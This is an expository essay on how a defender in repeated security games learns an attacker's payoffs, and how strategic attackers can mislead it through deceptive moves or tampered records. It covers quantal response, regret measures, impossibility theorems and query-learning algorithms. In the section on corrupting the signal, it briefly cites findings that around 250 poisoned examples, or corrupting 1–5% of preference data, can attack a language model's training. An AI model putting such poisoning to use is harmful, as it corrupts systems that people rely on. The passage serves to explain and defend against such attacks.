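# Learning against an opponent who can mislead the learner

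## What a defender learns from, and how an attacker can corrupt it

A defender meets an attacker many times, does not know what the attacker wants, and tries to infer it from what the attacker does. A spam filter learns from the messages spammers send, a ranger service from the places where poachers set snares, and an online shop from ratings that somebody may have paid for. The learning signal is whatever the defender learns from, such as observed attacks, rewards or labels. The attacker may know that its behaviour today shapes tomorrow's defence. It then has a reason to behave misleadingly, accepting a worse result now so that the defender draws the wrong lesson and plays worse later.

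### Commitment and the security game

In a single round, the defender fixes a strategy, the attacker observes it, and then the attacker acts. The fixed strategy is called a commitment, and it may be random. For example, a guard can commit to standing at one gate on three days out of four, with the days chosen by lot. The attacker's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff against that commitment. This order of play is called a Stackelberg game, and a player's Stackelberg value is the highest payoff it can get by committing to a fixed strategy when the other player best-responds.

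Committing to a strategy first, and letting the opponent see it, often helps a player. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small game in which the first player chooses between a and b and the second between c and d. Against c, the first player earns 1 from a and 0 from b; against d, 3 from a and 2 from b. The second player earns 1 for answering a with c or b with d, and 0 otherwise. If both move at once, a is always better than b for the first player, so the second plays c and the first earns 1. If the first player instead commits to choosing between a and b by a fair coin toss, the second player expects to earn the same from c and d. If it chooses d, the first player earns 2.5 on average.

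A security game applies this to protection. The defender has to spread a few guards, patrols or inspectors over a larger number of targets, and the attacker attacks one of them. The police at Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals and the US Coast Guard have all scheduled patrols this way, according to *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026). The standard model assumes that the attacker learns the probability that each target is guarded by watching over time, but cannot see where the guards are on the day of the attack. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that this assumption does not always hold, since some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe and some attackers will not bother to watch.

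What matters for a target is its coverage, the probability *c* that a guard is there. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, write the expected payoffs from an attack on it as

$$u^{d} = c\,r^{d} + (1-c)\,p^{d}, \qquad u^{a} = (1-c)\,r^{a} + c\,p^{a}.$$

Here $r^d$ is the defender's payoff when the attack fails and $p^d$ its payoff when the attack succeeds; $r^a$ is the attacker's payoff from success and $p^a$ its payoff from failure. More coverage of a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker at that target. Their interests need not be opposite overall, though, because they may rank the targets differently. The full list of the attacker's payoffs is called the attacker's type, and only the attacker knows it.

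Gan and colleagues work through an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either target and nothing otherwise. The attacker gets 3 from a success at A, 1 from a success at B, and 0 from a failure. Each cell below lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

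Suppose the guard stands at A with probability *c* and at B the rest of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is 3(1 − *c*) from attacking A and *c* from attacking B, and the two are equal at *c* = 3/4. If *c* is lower, say 0.7, the attacker chooses A (0.9 against 0.7) and the defender expects −0.3. If *c* is higher, say 0.8, the attacker switches to B (0.8 against 0.6), which is usually unguarded, and the defender expects −0.8. So the defender wants to raise *c* to 3/4 and no further. At (3/4, 1/4) the attacker is indifferent and, by convention, breaks the tie in the defender's favour by attacking A. The defender then expects −1/4 and the attacker 3/4.

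The usual justification for the convention about ties is reasonable enough, even though the convention looks like cheating. The defender can stop slightly short of 3/4, which makes A strictly better for the attacker and leaves the defender almost as well off.

A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can still play its maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result whatever the attacker does. Both targets matter equally to the defender, so that strategy is (1/2, 1/2), and it guarantees −1/2. Knowing the attacker's type is therefore worth 1/4 a round in this example, which is the most the defender can gain by learning. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs to compute its best commitment, whereas the attacker only has to see the commitment.

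A defender can find the switching point by experiment. It commits to 0.6 at A and sees an attack on A, then commits to 0.8 and sees an attack on B. It tries 0.7 next, and keeps halving the interval until it has closed in on 3/4. From that number it can infer that the attacker values A three times as highly as B. The defender learns only from which target the attacker chooses, so this inference depends on the attacker choosing honestly. An attacker that acted as if A and B were worth the same would move the switching point to 1/2.

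### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers do not always find their best response. Quantal response is a model of imperfect rationality in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, use its standard form, in which the probability of an attack on target *j* is proportional to the exponential of its payoff to the attacker, $U_j$:

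$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 the attacker picks a target at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. In the two-target game with coverage (1/2, 1/2), attacking A is worth 1.5 to the attacker and attacking B is worth 0.5. An attacker with λ = 1 attacks A about 73% of the time, and one with λ = 3 does so about 95% of the time.

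The model matters most when targets tie. If two targets give the attacker the same expected payoff, the formula gives them equal probability at every λ. At the supposedly optimal coverage (3/4, 1/4), both targets give the attacker an expected payoff of 3/4, so even a nearly flawless quantal attacker hits B half the time. The defender's expected payoff is then −1/2 instead of −1/4, which is no better than maximin. Changing the coverage to (0.7, 0.3) raises it to about −0.35 against an attacker with λ = 10. Larger games can have the same problem, because optimal commitments tend to produce ties. In two games that Rahman and colleagues built from published software vulnerabilities, the optimal commitment left five targets tied in one and nine in the other. Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor overstated the defender's payoff by about half a point in the first game and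 roughly seventeen points in the second.

### Many rounds

A defender can learn only if the game is repeated. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) describes such a game. In each round, the defender commits and the attacker responds, as before. Both see what happened, and the defender uses the history to choose its next commitment. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the defender's learning algorithm and can work out where each move will lead.

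Models differ in what the defender observes. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), the attacker's type is drawn at random each round, and the defender observes either both the type and the action or, in the harder version, only the action.

A myopic attacker maximises the current round's payoff and so best-responds every time, while a patient attacker will give up payoff now for more later. Patience is usually expressed as a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, with a payoff *k* rounds away multiplied by γ to the power *k*. Over a long game with γ = 0.9, giving up one unit today is worthwhile if it brings more than a ninth of a unit in every later round. With γ = 0.5, it has to bring more than one unit in every later round.

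*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-by-two game in which a patient attacker does better than a myopic one. We can call the attacker's actions "feint" and "strike", and the defender's "guard" and "relax". A feint earns the attacker nothing. A strike earns 1 against a guarding defender and a large amount, say 10, against a relaxed one. The defender earns about 1 for guarding against a strike or relaxing during a feint, and nothing otherwise. Both move at once, and the defender plays whatever would have worked best against the attacker's past moves. A myopic attacker strikes every round, always meets a guard, and earns 1 a round. An attacker who alternates feints and strikes earns 0, then 10, then 0, then 10, because after each feint the defender's best response to the past moves is to relax.

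Ahmadi and colleagues distinguish deception from unpredictability by defining honest play as a fixed mixed strategy that everybody knows. Randomness alone is then not deception, and a player's gain from deception is whatever it earns above its own Stackelberg value. By that measure, the alternating attacker gains almost nothing from its feints, since it would also average nearly 5 by openly announcing that it would strike slightly less than half the time. In other games in the same paper, the deceiver earns much more than it could with any announced strategy.

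Regret measures how well a defender has learned: it is the shortfall between what the defender earned and what some benchmark would have earned. The common benchmark is the best single action in hindsight. In Hartline (2026), a review titled *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, the average regret over *n* rounds is

$$\max_{a}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(u_t(a)-u_t(a_t)\bigr),$$

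where $u_t(a)$ is what action *a* would have paid in round *t* and $a_t$ is the action the learner took. A no-regret algorithm drives this average to zero against every sequence of payoffs. (Swap regret, a stricter measure, compares the learner with rules of the form "whenever I played this action, play that one instead".)

The formula holds the opponent's moves fixed, which is odd if the opponent would have reacted to different play. The alternative is regret against the Stackelberg value, which *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) defines as *T* times that value, minus what the player earned over *T* rounds. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the defender plays (3/4, 1/4) for a thousand rounds while an honest attacker keeps attacking A. The defender has no regret against the Stackelberg value, but has a regret of 1/4 a round against the best fixed action,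 because always guarding A would have stopped every one of those attacks. However, the attacker would have responded to that strategy by going to B and winning every time.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that the conflict can be unavoidable. Their defender chooses between two spam filters while senders adapt their messages to whichever is in use. Against messages adapted to it, the first filter errs 20% of the time and the second 25%, so committing to the first is better. Yet the second would err on only 5% of the messages adapted to the first, so a defender who keeps using the first accumulates regret against the best fixed action. A defender who keeps using the second has no regret by that measure, because the first would err on 90% of the messages adapted to the second. A claim that a learning rule has low regret is therefore hard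 to interpret without knowing which kind of regret was measured.

### Two ways to corrupt the signal

An attacker can mislead a learner through its own moves or by tampering with the records, and nearly every possible defense depends on which method it uses.

When the attacker works through its own moves, the record is accurate. The attack on B really took place; what misleads is the inference from it. Such a move has a price, since any departure from the best response gives up some payoff in that round. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, write down both sides of the bargain. In their game the defender keeps a running estimate *z* of the attacker's type, and the attacker's expected cost in a round is, up to a constant,

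$$D\,m^2 + q\,(z - z^{*})^2,$$

where *m* is how far the attacker strays from its myopic best response, *z*\* is the estimate it would like the defender to hold, and *D* and *q* are positive constants. The first term is the price of misleading. The second is what the attacker stands to save by it. Except when the type is exactly zero, *z*\* differs from the truth, so a patient attacker nearly always has something to gain from a wrong estimate.

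In tampering, the attacker falsifies the defender's observations of events that may be ordinary. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies this in the bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The attacker can alter each reward before the learner sees it. To make the learner settle on a particular inferior option, the attacker lowers the rewards of the others. Those options soon look worse, so the learner rarely tries them and the attacker has little left to falsify. Over *T* rounds, the learner picks the inferior option almost every time, while the total alteration grows only like the logarithm of *T*. The attacker could instead inflate the inferior option's rewards, but it would then have to alter the reward in nearly every round.

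Besides rewards, an attacker can tamper with the learner's actions and with its training labels. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the attacker swaps the learner's chosen option for the worst one available, and the learner attributes the poor result to the option it chose. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as control over part of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples, and distinguishes attackers who can also set the labels from those who cannot. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough. Kim and colleagues cite work in which around 250 poisoned examples sufficed to attack a language model's initial training, even as models and datasets grew. They also cite work in which corrupting 1–5% of the human preference judgements used in later training shifted a model's outputs.

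Tampering may not reduce the attacker's payoff in the game, so theorists usually limit it with a manipulation budget, which caps the total distortion of the learning signal. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives click fraud and fake ratings as examples of tampering. The budget goes further when the attacker sees the learner's choice before deciding whether to interfere, because the attacker can save it for options the learner rarely picks. Learners in this setting give rare observations extra weight, so one unit of corruption on an option with a 1% chance of selection moves the estimate by about 100 units.

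The division is imperfect, since Güçlü and colleagues also put a budget on an attacker who uses only its own moves, but it helps a defender choose a remedy. Secure logs and audits protect against falsified records, but not against an attacker whose recorded moves are all genuine. Against that attacker, the defender has to change what the attacker can gain from misleading moves, or rely less on what it observes.

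The main positions on how a defender should learn differ in what they assume about the attacker. Some assume the attacker is honest or predictable enough to model, and one assumes nothing about it. Others assume the attacker is limited in some way, such as in how long it will wait for its reward or how much of the signal it can distort.

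## Why an opponent's payoffs, rationality and learning rule are hard to infer

An attacker is hard to learn about even when it isn't trying to mislead the learner. Its payoffs and its rationality affect its behavior in much the same way, so they are hard to tell apart, and its behavior may keep changing because it is learning too. In some games, two fully rational players cannot both learn to predict each other, however long they play.

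### Payoffs and rationality

In the quantal response formula, the attacker's payoffs are always multiplied by λ, so the defender can at best learn the product. The attacker in the two-target game, with payoffs of 3 and 1 and λ = 1, attacks A 73% of the time when coverage is (1/2, 1/2).

Doubling the payoffs to 6 and 2 and halving λ leaves the attacker's behavior unchanged. Attacking A is now worth 3 instead of 1.5, and attacking B is worth 1 instead of 0.5, but halving λ brings the exponents back to 1.5 and 0.5, so the attacker still chooses A 73% of the time. The two changes cancel at every level of coverage, so no amount of data from this game can distinguish a careful attacker with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

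The defender can recover the ratio between the payoffs, but only by varying its coverage, so a defender who sticks to one schedule because it seems to work will never learn the ratio. At coverage (1/2, 1/2), an attacker with payoffs of 2 and 1 and λ = 2 attacks A 73% of the time, just as the original attacker does. At (3/4, 1/4), the original attacker attacks A half the time and the other attacks it 38% of the time.

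If the defender only wants to predict where attacks will fall in this same game, the missing scale does no harm, since the product is all the formula needs. The trouble starts when something changes the payoffs or the rationality but not both. Suppose a new penalty costs the attacker 1 unit whenever it attacks A, with coverage back at (1/2, 1/2). For the attacker with payoffs of 3 and 1, this wipes out A's advantage, and attacks split evenly. For the one with payoffs of 6 and 2, A keeps half its advantage and still draws 62% of attacks. (A defender could use such a penalty to measure the scale, provided it knew what the penalty was worth to the attacker, which is the kind of thing it was trying to find out.)

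λ also absorbs whatever the model leaves out. An attack on B may be a slip, or a sign that B is worth more than the defender thought, or an attempt to pass for a different type, and a single observed rate of 27% fits all of these.

### An opponent who is also learning

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker is fixed. Suppose instead that two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns, each switching to whatever beats the other's current choice. If the defender starts with rock, the attacker switches to paper, the defender to scissors, the attacker to rock, the defender to paper, the attacker to scissors, and the defender back to rock. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so each player uses each action a third of the time. Those frequencies match the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, in which both players choose at random. A defender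 who recorded only the totals would conclude that the attacker is unpredictable, even though each of the attacker's moves follows from the defender's last one.

A defender who spotted the pattern could win every time as long as the attacker kept to its rule. An attacker that learns would drop the rule after a run of losses, and the defender's records would then no longer reflect how the attacker plays. Discarding old data helps but makes the defender's estimates less precise. For a frequency near one half, the typical error is about 5 percentage points with 100 observations and 10 with 25.

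Fictitious play is a standard game-theoretic model of two players who both learn from totals. Each best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves, as the defender did against the feinting attacker earlier. The usual test case is matching pennies, which we can treat as a security game with one guard and two gates. Both sides choose a gate at once, and the defender wins if the choices match. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) explains that each player comes to believe the other is tossing a fair coin, although typically neither ever randomises. In some larger games even the frequencies fail to converge, and play follows cycles that are obvious to an outside analyst but that the players never notice.

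### Two impossibility theorems

Players in fictitious play are naive because each assumes the other doesn't learn. A more careful defender would hold a belief about how the attacker might play the whole repeated game, including how it reacts to what it sees, and would update that belief by Bayes' rule. Nachbar's paper examines how far this approach can work.

No forecasting rule can predict every attacker. For any rule, there is an attacker who always goes left when the rule gives the left gate a probability of one half or less, and always goes right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. So a defender can only hope to predict some smaller set of strategies, which Nachbar calls conventional, and the question is whether a reasonable set exists.

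Nachbar considers a set of strategies reasonable if it is neutral. A neutral set does not depend on the payoffs, and it treats the two players and their actions alike. It includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same strategy with left and right swapped. It does not shrink when a player gains an extra action, and it contains some deterministic strategies. Most natural limits on complexity give a neutral set, such as all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, or all those that a finite computer program can carry out.

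The theorem covers two-player games in which neither player has an action that does at least as well as their other actions whatever the opponent does. Both players know the payoffs, discount the future and best-respond to their beliefs. For at least one of them, if a belief lets that player learn to predict the course of play whenever both sides use conventional strategies, then no conventional strategy is a best response to that belief. The general result requires impatient players, but in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors it holds for any degree of patience.

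To see the proof in the two-gate example, suppose the defender has a conventional plan that uses no randomness and is optimal given its beliefs. By neutrality, the attacker's conventional set includes the plan of always going to the gate that the defender's plan leaves open. If the defender could learn to predict conventional play, it would come to expect to lose every round, and tossing a coin would be better, so its plan was not optimal. The argument also covers random plans, because if a random plan is optimal, so is every non-random plan it mixes.

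In Nachbar's own example, each side believes that the other always goes left, always goes right, or tosses a coin every round. None of these three strategies is a best response to that belief, because it is better to watch the first move and act on it. Suppose both sides open with left. The defender then guards the left gate from the second round on, and the attacker goes right. After the second round, the defender has seen one left and one right, which only the coin-tosser could have produced, so it thinks both gates are equally good and has no reason to switch. It can keep losing every round while still believing that the attacker is tossing a coin.

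Nachbar claims only that cautious beliefs are not enough to rule out failure, not that failure is certain or even likely. The abstract of the published version (1997) describes the outcome more starkly, with each player picking a strategy that the other was certain it would not pick. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to more general conditions on beliefs.

The problem extends beyond Bayesian updating and the particular sets of strategies that Nachbar considers. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no restriction on beliefs, on learning rules or on how far ahead the players look, but they add uncertainty about payoffs. They start from a two-player game such as matching pennies, where the players' interests are exactly opposed and every equilibrium uses every action with some probability. Before play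 begins, they shift each payoff by a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution. Each player sees only its own payoffs, though both know the distribution. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions. If the shifts are small enough then, for almost every draw of the payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, and that play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

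Here, the learner forecasts the probability that the opponent will play each action in the next round, not which action it will play. "Learning to predict" means that the average squared error of these forecasts goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

The argument is simplest for myopic players. If the attacker is certain to go left and the defender forecasts this well, the defender guards the left gate. But then an attacker who forecasts well would go right. Both can therefore forecast well only if they randomise, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when its options are worth exactly the same to it. If the defender forecasts that the attacker will go left with probability 0.127, for example, the defender is indifferent only if its payoffs satisfy one particular equation. After any given number of rounds there are finitely many possible histories, and so finitely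 many forecasts and equations. The probability that payoffs drawn from a continuum satisfy any of these equations is zero. Neither player therefore randomises, so at least one of them forecasts badly.

Foster and Young credit this version of the argument to Jordan. They extend it to patient players, who might have used elaborate conditional plans that are predictable without randomness. They show that if both players predicted well, each player's expected future payoff would stay close to zero. Both would then have to randomise for many rounds in a row, because a player who stopped would let the other profit. This would require long runs of exact indifference, which again have probability zero.

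Under this result, the player who never learns may be the attacker, and an outsider may still see orderly long-run frequencies, as in fictitious play. The proof also depends on exact optimisation. A quantal attacker randomises whether or not it is indifferent, and a defender might well learn its probabilities. Both theorems also assume that the players move simultaneously. If the defender commits and a myopic attacker sees the commitment, the attacker best-responds, and the halving search from the two-target game easily finds the attacker's switching point. The theorems are a bigger worry where attackers cannot observe the coverage and both sides adapt to each other's past actions.

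### What a prior belief has to contain

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved an earlier and more hopeful theorem in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. It applies to players who know their own payoffs, hold beliefs about their opponents' strategies, and maximise expected payoff in an infinitely repeated game. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, Bayesian updating leads in the long run to accurate prediction, and play comes to follow a Nash equilibrium.

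Formally, "compatible" means that the player's beliefs give positive probability to everything that has positive probability under the real strategies, a condition called absolute continuity. A simpler condition that guarantees this is a grain of truth, which means that the prior puts some weight, however small, on the opponent's real strategy.

Even a small prior probability on the truth can be enough for a defender to learn it. Suppose the defender gives a probability of 1% to an attacker who always goes right and 99% to one who chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin, and the attacker in fact always goes right. Each attack doubles the odds that the attacker always goes right. After seven attacks the defender considers this slightly more likely than not, and after fourteen it is more than 99% sure. If the prior probability had been zero, it would have stayed at zero after any number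 of attacks.

A strategy is a complete plan for the repeated game, so the defender's prior has to include the attacker's learning rule and its reaction to every move the defender might make. Nachbar's theorem shows how hard it is to arrange such a prior in advance, because the defender's best response to a broad belief tends to fall outside the set of strategies that the attacker, reasoning in the same way, had considered. However, the prior does not strictly need a grain of truth, meaning a positive probability on the attacker's actual strategy. A person learning the bias of a coin from a smooth prior gives the exact bias probability zero and still ends up predicting well.

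Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is stronger than necessary. For play to converge to equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Norman shows that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where both players gain from being predictable. This is less reassuring for a defender, because an attacker usually gains from being unpredictable.

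Even where Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds, the defender may not learn enough to choose better patrols. Nachbar notes that players who correctly predict the actual course of play can still be wrong about what would happen if play went differently. A defender could forecast every attack under its present patrols without knowing how the attacker would respond to different ones.

### How long learning takes

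A defender who openly commits to a strategy against myopic attackers avoids the impossibility theorems, but may still need an impractical number of rounds. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* studies a defender who knows neither the payoffs of the possible attacker types nor how common each type is. Suppose it takes up to *L* bits to write each payoff as a fraction. If the defender sees only the attacker's action after each round, then for any learning algorithm there is a game in which the algorithm's regret against the best commitment is at least of order $2^{2L}$, over a number of rounds of the same order. The games in the proof have only three defender actions, four attacker actions and three equally likely types.

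The defender earns 1 when the attacker takes one particular action and 0 otherwise. All three attacker types take that action only if the defender's commitment lies in one small region, which could be in about $2^{2L}$ places. Outside that region, the defender sees the same response wherever the region is, so a failed attempt rules out one place and reveals nothing about the others. With 32-bit payoffs, the regret is of order $2^{64}$, and that many rounds would take nearly 600 billion years at one round a second.

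This is a worst case, and learning does end eventually. But learning is much faster against a single attacker type. For that case, the paper uses an existing procedure in which the number of rounds grows only about in proportion to *L*, as one would expect from the halving search, since each round settles roughly one more binary digit of the switching point.

The paper's remedy is for somebody to tell the defender, after each round, which type it has just faced. The defender still doesn't know the payoffs, but it can now sort its observations by type. The algorithm runs in epochs, each with a target precision ε that is half that of the epoch before, and an epoch has three steps:

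1. The defender plays any commitment still under consideration for about 1/ε² rounds, counts how often each type appears, and sets aside the rare ones.
2. For each common type that it has not yet studied, it maps out which commitments lead to which response. To put a question to one type, it repeats a commitment until that type turns up, which takes about 1/ε rounds.
3. It discards every commitment that its estimates show to be worse than the best by more than a multiple of ε.

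The discarding limits the defender's loss in each round of an epoch to a constant multiple of ε. An epoch lasts about 1/ε² rounds, so its total loss is at most about 1/ε. This bound doubles from one epoch to the next because ε halves, so the last epoch dominates the total. After *T* rounds, ε has fallen to around 1/√T, so the regret is at most about √T, ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, even one that knows every type's payoffs.

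The guarantee's most demanding condition is feedback that identifies the attacker's type. A defender could plausibly get this where the police arrest the attacker or investigators can tie an intrusion to a known group, but much less plausibly from a snare in a forest. The number of defender actions must also be small, since the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with it. The types must arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and each must honestly best-respond when it arrives.

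### Attackers who come and go

Real populations of attackers change over time. A network intruder may gain compromised machines, for instance, and poachers set more snares in some seasons than in others. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models attackers whose number, types and intensity (the number of targets one attacker hits at once) vary from round to round. It shows that a defender who responds to past frequencies can do badly even if the defender knows everyone's payoffs and every attacker best-responds.

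Their example has one guard and two targets. The defender gains 1/4 from stopping an attack on target 1 and 1 from stopping one on target 2, and loses 1/4 whenever an attack succeeds. The attacker gets 1/2 from a success at target 1, 1 from a success at target 2, and nothing from a failure. Only two commitments are ever worth using. One is to guard target 2 always, in which case an attacker with a single attack goes to target 1. The other is to guard target 1 a third of the time, which is just enough to make the single attack go to target 2 instead (with ties broken in the defender's favour). The defender's expected payoffs are:

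| | One target attacked | Both targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard target 2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Guard target 1 a third of the time | 7/12 | 1/2 |

Always guarding target 2 is better if double attacks outnumber single ones by more than ten to three. The attacks repeat every thirteen rounds, with single attacks in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and double attacks in the rest, so the ratio over a full cycle is exactly ten to three.

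In each round, the defender uses whichever commitment would have done best so far. After the first round it has seen only a double attack, so it guards target 2, and a single attack follows. Dividing the guard now has the better record, so the defender does that through three double attacks. By then guarding target 2 has the better record again, and the next attack is a single one. The defender earns at most 4.5 over the cycle, whereas keeping to either commitment throughout would have earned 6.75. This shortfall of at least 9/4 recurs in every cycle, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Chen and colleagues also give a six-round cycle with two attacker types, in which the shortfall is at least 7/12 per cycle.

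The damage comes entirely from the timing, since the record is accurate and no attacker gives up any payoff in the round it plays. A changing population would be unlikely to produce this exact sequence by chance, but an opponent who could predict the defender's next commitment could produce it on purpose. Predictable rules have this weakness in general. Hartline proves that every deterministic learning rule suffers constant regret per round against some sequence of payoffs.

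Chen and colleagues' remedy is to make the defender less predictable. Before each round, it adds random noise to its record of past attackers and then chooses the best commitment for the altered record. When the two commitments are nearly tied, as they are throughout the thirteen-round cycle, the noise decides between them, and the opponent can no longer arrange for the choice to be wrong. (This is one of the regret-minimising rules, which have a larger theory of their own.) With at most *C* attackers a round, *K* types and at most *F* targets per attacker, the expected regret is at most

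$$4CF\sqrt{K(F+1)\,T}.$$

In the two-target example, this guarantee comes to about 14√T, while a defender who follows the record exactly loses about 0.17 a round. The guarantee therefore becomes better than that loss only after about 6,400 rounds, although the noisy rule may do better than its guarantee before then. In the paper's simulation of the example, a rival method that settled on dividing the guard did better than the noisy rule. The paper attributes this to the example's construction, in which that fixed commitment happens to be as good as any.

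The bound holds even if the attackers react to everything the defender has done so far, as long as they are fixed before the defender draws its noise for the round. It also requires the defender to learn every attacker's type and intensity after the round. Chen and colleagues have a second algorithm, also with regret of order √T, for a defender who sees only how many attacks fell on each target. This algorithm requires the whole sequence of attackers to be fixed before play begins, so the sequence cannot depend on what the defender does. Both algorithms require the defender to know the payoffs of every possible type. The epoch-based algorithm does not, but it requires a population that never changes.

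## Learn a model of the attacker and respond to it

On the first position, a defender should infer what the attacker wants from its behaviour, then commit to the best strategy against an attacker with those goals. Knowing the attacker's goals can reduce the defender's losses. Suppose one guard protects three targets, A, B and C. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at any target, while the attacker gains 3 at A but only 2 at B or C. Both get 0 if the attack fails. Without information about the attacker, the safest plan is to spend a third of the guard's time at each target. The attacker then always goes to A, where the guard is absent two-thirds of the time, so the defender's expected payoff is −2/3. A defender who knew the attacker's payoffs would choose coverage of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which makes the three targets equally attractive to the attacker, and would expect −1/2.

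Security agencies usually estimate attackers' payoffs from expert judgement and past data, but Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) warn in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* that a bad estimate can lead to serious losses. A defender could choose a commitment that works tolerably well against a range of possible attackers, but it would then do worse against the one it faces. Learning avoids this drawback and needs no prior information. Blum and colleagues concede that experimenting on terrorists is questionable, but think it perfectly reasonable in routine operations against, say, smugglers.

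Many attackers also have little reason to mislead the learner. A smuggler who crosses a border only once, for example, gains nothing if the guards learn the wrong lesson from that crossing.

### Mapping the attacker's best responses

Query learning extends the halving search from the two-target game to larger games. Each commitment the defender tries is a query. If the coverage in the three-target game is (*a*, *b*, *c*), the attacker prefers A to B when 3(1 − *a*) > 2(1 − *b*), or equivalently when 3*a* − 2*b* < 1. The attacker's preference therefore switches along a straight line, and boundaries like this divide the possible commitments into convex regions, one for each target. Inside a region the attacker's response never changes, so the defender's payoff is linear and a standard linear program finds the best commitment there. The defender then compares the best commitments from all the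 regions.

So the work lies in finding the boundaries. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, do it as follows:

1. Try random commitments until every response with a reasonably large region has appeared at least once.
2. For each response, keep an overestimate of its region. At first, this is the whole space of commitments.
3. Pick a commitment where two overestimates overlap, and query it. The answer differs from at least one of the two responses. Search by halving between this commitment and a known example of that response, until the search reaches a boundary.
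4. Query a small cluster of points around the place where the search ended, and run further halving searches between pairs that draw different responses. This gives enough points to fix the whole boundary.
5. Cut the overestimates along the new boundary, and repeat from step 3 until none overlap.

In the three-target game, an attacker facing (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) chooses A and one facing (0.6, 0, 0.4) chooses B. Halving the segment between these points gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), where the response switches. A second switching point nearby determines the line 3*a* − 2*b* = 1.

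With *m* defender actions, *n* attacker actions and payoffs of *L* bits, this takes on the order of (1/ε)*n* log *n* + *mn*²*L* queries, where ε is the smallest region's share of the space. The first term can be very large, because random trials rarely hit a small region. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* that ε can be as small as about $2^{-mL}$, which would make the method no better than brute force even for a defender with two actions.

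In a security game, each of the defender's actions is a whole assignment of guards to targets, so the number of actions can be very large. Twenty guards who can each stand at one of two targets have about a million possible assignments. Blum and colleagues work instead with the 40 coverage probabilities. The regions are still convex in this smaller space. The attacker's response to a commitment shows whether it lies inside a given region, and an existing algorithm can use such answers to optimise over a convex region if it starts from a point well inside. To find starting points, Blum and colleagues optimise over the targets they already know about. If the attacker responds by choosing a different target, the commitment is a point in a new region. For *n* targets, the method finds a nearly optimal commitment with about $n^{6.5}L$ queries, ignoring logarithms.

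Peng and colleagues reduce this to about $n^3L$ with a simpler way of looking for undiscovered targets. The defender picks a known target and considers the commitments under which the attacker might still choose it. From these, it takes the one that protects the target most, removes all protection from every target the attacker has never chosen, and queries the result. The known target is then as unattractive as it can be within that set of commitments, and the unseen targets are as attractive as they can ever be. If the attacker still chooses the known target, it will not choose an unseen target under any commitment in the set.

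Suppose the defender has found A, B and the boundary between them. The commitment that covers A most heavily is (3/5, 2/5, 0). The attacker would earn 6/5 at A or B but 2 at the unguarded C, so it attacks C and the defender discovers the third region. After the defender adds C's boundaries, the same calculation gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is the best commitment.

The shortcut works because a target's appeal to the attacker depends only on the coverage of that target. Other Stackelberg games lack this property, and Peng and colleagues prove that the number of queries can then grow exponentially. In their construction, one of the attacker's actions matters greatly to the defender, but the attacker takes it only when the defender divides its time almost equally among one particular half of its actions. The defender has to find that half by trial. There are 184,756 possible halves if the defender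 has 20 actions, and about 138 billion if it has 40.

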